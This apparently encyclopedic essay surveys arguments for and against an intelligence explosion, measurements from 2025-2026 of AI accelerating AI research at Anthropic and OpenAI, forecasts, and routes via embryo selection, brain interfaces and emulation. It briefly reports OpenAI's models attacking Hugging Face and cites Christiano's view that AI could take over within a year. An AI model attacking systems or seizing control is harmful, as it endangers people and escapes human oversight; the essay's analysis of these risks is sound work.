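Walsh thinks believers confuse being good at a task with being good at improving oneself. In the years before he wrote, deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this did not improve deep learning itself, which still depended on human designers. People, too, find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn. IQ scores rose only slowly over the last century, and raising one's own is as hard as ever. A machine might therefore match people at every ordinary task and still be unable to make itself more intelligent.

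Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of the six objections. He answers that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. This is true, but it does not help a believer, because the intelligence explosion is supposed to explain how superintelligence arises.

The progress of AI since 2016 provides a better answer. A speech recogniser cannot write a learning algorithm, but today's language models can write and correct the kind of software that AI researchers use. Walsh's example is out of date, but his distinction still matters, because an AI system can be an excellent programmer and still contribute little to choosing what to try next. One step in the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate is how far skill at tasks leads to better AI.

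Riemer and Peter add that a trained model does not learn from what it does. Training sets the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds, and using the model normally leaves them unchanged. A model therefore does not get better at research by spending a year on a project, as a scientist would, and so it seems unable to improve itself by working. Bostrom's comparison with a new recruit was about the same weakness.

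This is broadly true of the leading systems of 2026, although they can keep notes and read them later. But it does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because in Good's argument each machine designs a better successor instead of improving itself. A model that learns nothing from its work can still produce code, experimental results and training examples for the next model. The lack of continual learning would slow the process, since each round would have to wait for a company to train and test a new model.

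### Problems that stay hard

Some problems grow harder much faster than computers improve. If a computer has just enough time to check every order in which a driver could visit 20 towns, one a million times faster could do the same for only 24. Other problems are "undecidable", meaning that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. Walsh concludes that a superhuman machine would still run into many problems that it couldn't solve well. It would also be limited by physical laws, and perhaps by other limits that appear only in complex systems. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate, based on primate brain sizes, that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships.

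The mathematics is correct, and no new AI system will change it. But people have transformed the world without being able to solve these problems either. Drivers manage with good routes instead of perfect ones, and Walsh acknowledges that AI often does the same. Yampolskiy points out that a machine does not have to solve the unsolvable to count as superintelligent. (He also suggests that quantum computers could escape the limits, but they cannot solve undecidable problems.)

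He also has a mathematical reply to Walsh's argument from diminishing returns. Gains can keep shrinking and still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on. But that series takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, which is too slow to call an explosion.

Hutter considers a more basic possibility, that intelligence itself has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and more intelligence would not improve on that. His general measure of intelligence also has a maximum, reached by a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. At face value, this maximum rules out unlimited growth in intelligence.

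A ceiling on intelligence would prevent an infinite explosion but not necessarily a very large one, depending on how far below the ceiling people are. Hutter doubts that they are close to it, though he cannot rule it out. He adds that a tiny difference in score might decide which of two very advanced agents wins a contest, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

### Minds and their surroundings

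François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. His main argument, as Yudkowsky quotes it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Every intelligence is specialised for certain problems, a certain body and certain surroundings.
2. Most human ability comes from language, books, tools and other people, and not from the brain alone.
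3. Improving a brain, natural or artificial, therefore does little good unless its surroundings improve with it.
4. An AI cannot race ahead in isolation, and intelligence will grow only as fast as civilisation does.

In the podcast clip *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet also complains that the idea of an explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence.

For the first premise, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answers with a rule for predicting coin flips. The rule puts the chance of heads at

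(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a 151/227 chance, or about two-thirds. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, neither this rule nor any other would beat guessing. But real coins can be biased, and the rule's estimate will approach any coin's bias after enough flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well only for coins with about that bias. A person is more general than either rule because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. So in a world with patterns, some minds are more general than others, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people are the most general possible.

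Chollet supports the second premise with the case of children who grow up in the wild and never acquire language. He adds that people with very high IQs do not take over the world, as they should if brains were what mattered. Yudkowsky replies that even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the small differences between people reveal little about a machine that differs from them far more. He compares Chollet's reasoning to studying the cleverest chimpanzees and concluding that no human will ever walk on the Moon.

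AI's development since 2017 has affected the two premises differently. Chollet described the AI of the time as extremely specialised, with systems that could play Go or sort images into categories. That description is out of date, because a single language model can now write programs, translate novels and answer questions about chemistry. But language models acquired these abilities by training on vast amounts of human writing, which supports Chollet's claim that ability depends on culture. This training also weakens his conclusion, because it lets a machine absorb much of that written culture in a single run.

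Machines cannot absorb what nobody has discovered yet. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to Chollet is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. Go has exact rules and can be learned without physical experiments, but a machine testing a drug has to wait for cells, animals or patients to respond. Chollet's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect delays in fields that depend on the physical world. It is much weaker for software, where a machine can run many of its own tests.

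### Does it have to understand anything?

Searle objects that computers have no minds of their own. As COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises his reasoning, a computer can add 2 and 2 and display 4, but the 4 means nothing until a person interprets it. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), quotes passages in which Searle adds that real motives require consciousness. He concludes that machines have no intelligence, motives or agency in the literal sense, so there is no real danger of superintelligent computers deciding by themselves to kill people.

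Searle grants that behaviour is enough "for many purposes", such as flying planes and winning at chess. Hibbard replies that the danger of AI also lies in its behaviour, and an intelligence explosion depends on behaviour too. If a machine with no understanding designs a better chip, the chip will run just as fast as if a conscious engineer had designed it, and the next machine can use it. The process would be slower if a person had to interpret every design, but a machine that sends its designs straight to an automated factory does not need an interpreter.

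A singularity of the kind Good described could happen without conscious machines. Whether any AI system of 2026 is conscious is an open question, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the company would have been in just as much danger if Searle were right about them.

Kurzweil's merger of people and machines raises a separate problem. If the machine part is not conscious, a person who replaces more and more of their brain might gradually cease to exist while their behaviour carries on. A review of Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books raises another: if someone makes a thousand copies of himself, are they all him, and which of them gets to vote? Hutter's personal view is that a copy of a human mind would keep its consciousness and identity. These problems matter to anyone who hopes to live through a singularity, but they do not make one less likely.

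Adriana Braga, a communication scholar, and Robert Logan, a physicist, argue more broadly in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017) that human intelligence includes curiosity, imagination, emotion, purpose, values and humour, all of which depend on a sense of self. They conclude that computers can never equal human intelligence because they have no self, and that the singularity is basically science fiction.

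Braga and Logan admit that they chose these traits subjectively, and they say that comparing human and machine intelligence is like comparing apples and oranges. If so, nobody can say whether machines will stay below the human level or rise above it. They also accept that a singularity might be possible if it did not involve duplicating human intelligence. Good's argument requires machines that are better than people at designing machines, not artificial people, so Braga and Logan concede most of what a believer needs.

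Logan and Braga (2020), who edited the essay collection *AI and the Singularity*, conclude that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence, and cite a gravitational-wave detection as evidence. A detector in Washington State picked up waves from two merging neutron stars, but software had rejected the matching signal from a detector in Louisiana because of a glitch. The scientist Reed Essick found the rejected signal by going through the data himself. The case is a good reason to have people check automated results, but one program's failure cannot show what all future programs will be unable to do.

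Some traits on their list matter, however. A machine could set off an intelligence explosion without humour or joy, but probably not without the ability to tell a promising experiment from a pointless one. Researchers can test whether an AI system chooses good experiments without first deciding whether it has a self.

### Would anyone see it?

Hutter asks who could observe an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world on computers that keep getting faster. If the computers speed up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice nothing. At 1,000 times normal speed, they would live through almost three years in one of our days, but their clocks would run faster too. They could detect the change only by looking at the outside world, where everyone would seem to be slowing down.

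If the extra computing power goes into creating more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might. Hutter thinks an explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if algorithms improve. He gives no calculation to support this view, which conflicts with the growth model in which r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

People outside the virtual world could at first record events in it and replay them slowly, but they would fall increasingly far behind. Eventually they might see only noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. If the software society also kept converting more matter into computers, it would compete with humans for resources, and humans might not survive to observe anything. Hutter concludes that insiders might experience ordinary progress while outsiders saw incomprehensible change,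 and that neither would necessarily perceive an explosion of intelligence.

This seems too strong, even in his own scenario. Insiders could keep a list of problems they once couldn't solve and see how many they can solve now. Outsiders could notice new medicines, new factories or an economy that doubled every month without following the machines' thoughts. Long before the machines became incomprehensible, people could give them difficult tasks and record which ones they completed.

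## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

Several organisations give AI systems difficult tasks and record which ones they complete. Others count the code, discoveries or hours of work that AI contributes to research. These figures can help show whether AI is speeding up AI research, and whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups. There is now fairly good evidence of a speed-up, at least at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The evidence that it leads to further speed-ups is much weaker, because research could double its pace once and then stay there.

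### The public trends

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, also from Epoch AI, fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

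Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI can't have contributed much to the change, since Anthropic reports that Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's new code before February 2025. AI progress can therefore speed up because people find a better training method, without AI helping with the research.

In September 2026 Epoch estimated that its index had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points a year it had measured earlier. By this measure, AI was improving quickly in 2026 but no faster than in 2025.

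METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the length of task that the model completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this method puts very easy and very hard tests on one scale, from programming steps that take a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

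The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A five-hour horizon describes how much human work a model can replace with a 50% chance of success. It does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours, as METR stressed in a January 2026 note, and models usually finish a task much faster than people do.

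The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. It argues that at least one of three explanations must be true: the pace is temporary, models will master the tests without reaching human-level AI, or human-level AI is on course for the late 2020s.

The strongest models have since become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that METR's 95% range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might therefore be a statistical artefact. In May, METR said that any measurement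 above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks. Harder tasks would solve that problem, but a time horizon would still show only how fast models were improving, not whether AI was causing the improvement.

### How much faster do people work with AI?

METR measured the effect of AI on programming by having open-source programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later round, programmers who had taken part before finished tasks 18% faster with AI, but the range of uncertainty ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, again with a range that included a slowdown. When METR published these later results in February 2026, it concluded that AI was probably speeding up such work by late 2025. It could no longer tell by how much, because the experiment was missing some programmers and tasks that AI might have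 helped far more.

People's estimates of their own gains from AI are larger. In a survey of technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's experiments had already shown that such estimates can be unreliable.

Faster research should also lead to more discoveries. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked public records of discoveries for a change in pace around January 2026. They found that the discovery of software security flaws had sped up sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat. They found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, such as more efficient algorithms. Optimisations are closer to AI research than security flaws or theorems are, so this result favours the sceptics, although AI companies may be keeping their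 best optimisations secret.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to The Decoder, the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still means Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and concise as the old.

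In a simple model, a large rise in code can produce a smaller rise in research. If research output depends equally on coding and on everything else, it is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8, if everything else stays the same. If coding has only a third of the weight, output doubles. Some of Kwa's colleagues reject his assumptions, and Anthropic found that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

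In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 employees how much Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, increased their output. The median answer was a factor of four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood's author considered that very unlikely, and Anthropic also thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

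METR had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. In a review published in May, it objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and concluded that the survey was little use for judging the overall risk.

### How much research does AI lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

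Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, examined these figures in a guest post that month on the economics blog Noahpinion. He notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but did not complete any autonomously. He doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, and his main evidence is similar figures from OpenAI.

OpenAI grouped its internal research tasks by how long they would take a person. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and it was much the same in July alone.

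Tests such as METR's suggest that models can handle much longer tasks than OpenAI's own research found. Epoch's rule of thumb is that five extra points on its index roughly double a model's time horizon. Naam calculates from this that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around four hours, 16 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's research. He grants that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is much too large for that to explain all of it.

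Part of the gap may come from how strictly people judge the work. METR's *Notes* describe a study of AI-written software fixes that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of these fixes.

OpenAI's figures are strong evidence that AI could not run a research programme alone in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about the pace of research, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save a researcher a lot of time.

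### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published a report on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

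METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The main public evidence for this is AECI, a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

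Outsiders cannot check this number. The statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting explains in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* that AECI follows Epoch's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic published the scores only as a plot, so the consultant had to read the values off it. The tests behind the index also change. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the earlier 25, and the consultant found in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that the values for earlier models had all shifted slightly.

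The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's previous estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real, but grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change in the trend.

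METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Before it was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that omitting them made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

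That judgement deserves some weight, partly because METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. It had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

METR also explains how it could be wrong. AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look more impressive. METR could also be underestimating progress, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AI may take over more research tasks.

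Anthropic could have doubled its pace even though Epoch's public index shows no acceleration in 2026. Epoch's index tracks the best released model from any company, while AECI tracks one company's models, including unreleased ones. A company that starts behind can speed up without changing the overall trend. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index in November, so Anthropic's faster progress had not given it a lead among released models by this measure. OpenAI may have sped up as well, but METR's report covers only Anthropic.

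### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Anthropic could have sped up because it had more chips, more staff or better ideas. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI was responsible, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in computing power might explain it. METR later saw the company's figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

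METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, "perhaps ≈80%". This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if the pace has risen to 1.3, and about 2.1 times if it has risen to 3.

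The 80% is METR's judgement after seeing evidence it cannot publish. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Taken literally, it would be evidence against an explosion. If 12 times as much effective labour only doubled the pace of progress, each doubling of labour raised the pace by about a fifth. Either the employees greatly overestimated their gains, or something other than labour, such as chips for experiments, was limiting the research.

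The doubling still surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

As Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction suggests, a speed-up sustains itself only if each gain produces another at least as large. If each gain produces one only a fifth as large, a 1% increase in the pace of research levels off at 1.25% (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …).

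Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. In this example, each gain would currently produce a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large. He argues that research faces diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI speeds it up less, and that further acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields where machines can check their own answers, but thinks a runaway explosion would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

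METR's finding is consistent with this, because Anthropic could have doubled its pace by using AI much more heavily, even if each further improvement in AI adds little. But Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of accelerating progress, and METR's evidence from inside Anthropic has since weakened that claim.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, since r could still be above 1.

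METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the main evidence against Garicano and Imas. It is difficult to weigh because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public report.

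In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain acceleration. This is compatible with what METR found in November, because AI can make research much faster for a few years before the feedback becomes self-sustaining, or even if it never does.

### The forecasts of autumn 2026

METR's report changed some forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will be able to take over AI research. One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, moved his median date from about 2030 to 2027. In a post on the November forecasts, Zvi quotes him saying that all the group's forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They see a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

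Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. He had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR found at only about 4%. The group calculates that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

Paul Christiano, who had asked under Felten's post how fast the economy could grow, gave three days of lectures in November. He also predicted very rapid progress in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until they have much better safety and security.

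A September paper by more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was more tentative. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

These forecasts are not all independent evidence for an explosion. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest single influence on its new dates, so if the report is wrong, the project loses much of its reason for changing them. Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

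Forecasters also disagree about which measurement to extrapolate. *AI 2027* projected that by July 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 11 hours. OpenAI's figure for its own research that month was 15 minutes, which Naam takes as evidence that reality is far behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project looks at how much AI speeds up research and finds that reality is ahead of the scenario. Both can be right, because AI can help people work faster while remaining poor at working alone. But an intelligence explosion would eventually require AI to do nearly all the work.

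Anthropic's figures show that the share of its research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Given the rise so far, the projection is not absurd. But it assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first, and companies would naturally start with the easiest.

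Patel gives a reason to expect AI to become good at the remaining tasks too. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. He argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and that both let AI practise thousands of times on problems whose answers can be checked. An AI doing this research would work at about ten times human speed, day and night, and get through roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person.

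Progress in mathematics has continued. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in the subject, and that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. A computer can check such a proof step by step, but a new training method may need an expensive trial in a large model. Fifty times as much thinking could therefore speed up AI research by far less than fifty times, because compute is a bottleneck.

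### What to look for next

Believers and sceptics should expect different results over the next year or two. The thresholds in this table are rough.

| Measure | Latest reading | Would favour an explosion | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's internal index | 1.9 times the old pace | Rises to 3 or 4 times, without faster growth in chips | Stays near 2 or falls back |
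| Length of OpenAI research task with 80% success | About 15 minutes | Reaches days | Stays below an hour |
| Anthropic research tasks that Claude completes autonomously | None | A large and growing share | None, or only short ones |
| Epoch's public index | 14 points a year | Well above 14 for a year or more | 14 or less |
| Research cost of each further gain | Rising | Levels off or falls | Keeps rising |

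Whether Anthropic's research keeps accelerating matters more than its current pace. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate for several years, AI would have made research faster without setting off an intelligence explosion. The case for self-sustaining feedback would be much stronger if the pace kept rising while staff and computing power grew no faster than before.

A deliberate slowdown would make these results harder to interpret. If companies held back training or experiments for safety reasons, their models would improve more slowly even if AI could greatly speed up AI research. Anyone using a slower trend as evidence against an explosion would need to know how much research the companies had chosen not to do.

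In November OpenAI published a different measure, the perplexity of its models after the first stage of training, and proposed that others use it to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives ten possible next words equal probability has a perplexity of 10. The measure does not depend on a list of tasks that can become too easy for models, but taking it after the first stage leaves out the later training that produces reasoning models. Epoch thinks this later training drove the acceleration of 2024.

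More outside access would help most. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic has promised its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing, and OpenAI has agreed to accept some form of embedded evaluators. If evaluators at OpenAI also found that the pace had doubled, an unusually slow start at Anthropic could no longer explain the result.

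## Could a singularity come without autonomous AI?

Even if outside evaluators found that AI research was slowing down, a singularity might still come by another route. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different text of his NASA paper, lists four ways in which technology could produce intelligence greater than ours:

- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks and their users "wake up" as superhuman entities.
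- People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human mind.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. People already have working minds, which engineers could try to improve without first finding out what a mind is. Eden treats the result as a separate kind of singularity, in which people become superintelligent, and complains that the press keeps confusing it with the AI kind.

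AI has advanced much faster than the alternatives since 1993. Whether any of them could still cause a singularity depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long the round takes, because an intelligence explosion requires the rounds to get shorter.

### Genetic selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. If scientists fully understood the genes that affect intelligence, parents could pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated the gain at about 4 IQ points for the better of two embryos and 24 for the best of a thousand.

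His figures fit a simple model in which the genetic part of IQ follows a bell curve among one couple's embryos, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.5 points. The expected gain is 7.5 points times the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo exceeds the average.

| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo, in standard deviations | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
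| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Real gains would be smaller. A few companies already sell such tests to parents, but the tests predict only a small part of the inherited differences in intelligence. If a test's predictions correlated at 0.3 with the true genetic values, choosing the best of ten would gain about 3.5 points instead of 11.5.

A modest rise in average IQ can still greatly increase the number of exceptionally able people. If every child gained the full 11.5 points and the spread of IQ stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to 1.3%, a more than ninefold increase. If parents used selection for only one child in a hundred, the number above 145 would rise by about 8%. This case is closer to what Vinge feared when he wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

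Time is the main obstacle to an intelligence explosion through embryo selection. A child conceived in 2027 is unlikely to do independent research before about 2050. Four rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would take roughly a century and add at most 46 IQ points. The rounds would not get shorter, because more intelligent scientists cannot make children grow up faster.

Bostrom suggested a shortcut in which scientists make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo, combine them into new embryos and select again. Many generations could then pass in the laboratory before any child is born. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years. Biologists have bred mice from laboratory-made eggs and sperm, but nobody has yet produced a human child this way. Bostrom thought a well-organised society of the resulting people might collectively amount to a superintelligence.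 These people would still need about twenty years to grow up, and later rounds of selection would have less genetic variation to work with. The result would be one very large jump in intelligence, which might transform human affairs without any runaway process.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce argues for a runaway process in which people repeatedly rewrite their own genetic code until they reach superintelligence. Changing the genes of living adults would avoid the wait for a new generation. Bostrom, however, doubted that gene therapy or drugs could raise intelligence very far.

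### Joining brains to computers

Vinge thought that a direct link to the brain would be feasible if it carried little information. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel to the ones a brain already has would be much harder. He speculated that the electrodes might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming, and suggested experiments on animals.

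Brain implants in 2026 are still medical devices. They let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, which is close to the use Vinge had in mind for his slow link. None has made a healthy person anywhere near superintelligent.

A faster connection might not help much, because a reader is limited by how fast she can understand the words. If each word carries 10 bits of information, someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in 40 bits a second. By Vinge's estimate, the optic nerve could carry 25,000 times as much. Bostrom argued that designing an interface good enough to make someone superintelligent would be as hard as building human-level AI. If he was right, this route could not lead to a singularity before human-level AI was possible.

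Engineers could replace the computer half of such a partnership every year, but the brain half would stay the same. In the merger Kurzweil expects, nearly all the thinking would eventually happen in the machine half, so the merger depends on AI too.

People can also team up with computers without surgery. Vinge proposed letting such teams enter chess tournaments, and thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Mixed teams did outplay chess programs for some years, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner. The same could happen in research. Chatbots already offer a form of intelligence amplification, but the gains from year to year come from improvements in the AI.

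### Why Bostrom expected machines to outrun brains

Some of Bostrom's reasons apply to any route that keeps a biological brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster than the 120 metres a second that nerve signals can reach. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, whereas a company can keep adding chips to a computer.

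The comparisons of speed are weaker evidence than they seem. A brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once, and thinking faster would not enable Walsh's dog to play chess. The difference in how long each round of improvement takes is more convincing, since a company can train a new model in months.

A successful programme of genetic selection for intelligence might end in an AI-led singularity instead of a biological one, because more intelligent scientists would be better at AI research.

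### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would give a human mind the advantages of a machine. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

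Once one brain emulation worked, progress could be very fast. A company could copy an excellent researcher thousands of times and run the copies on faster and faster chips. The hard part is making the first one, because researchers would have to record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring after death, and build a model that combines the two.

The largest complete map so far is of a fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many. In 2020 the same team and its partners published a checked map of half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons. At that rate of growth, the record would double about every 2.2 years and reach a human brain in a little over 40 years. This projection rests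 on only two maps, and progress could easily be much faster or slower.

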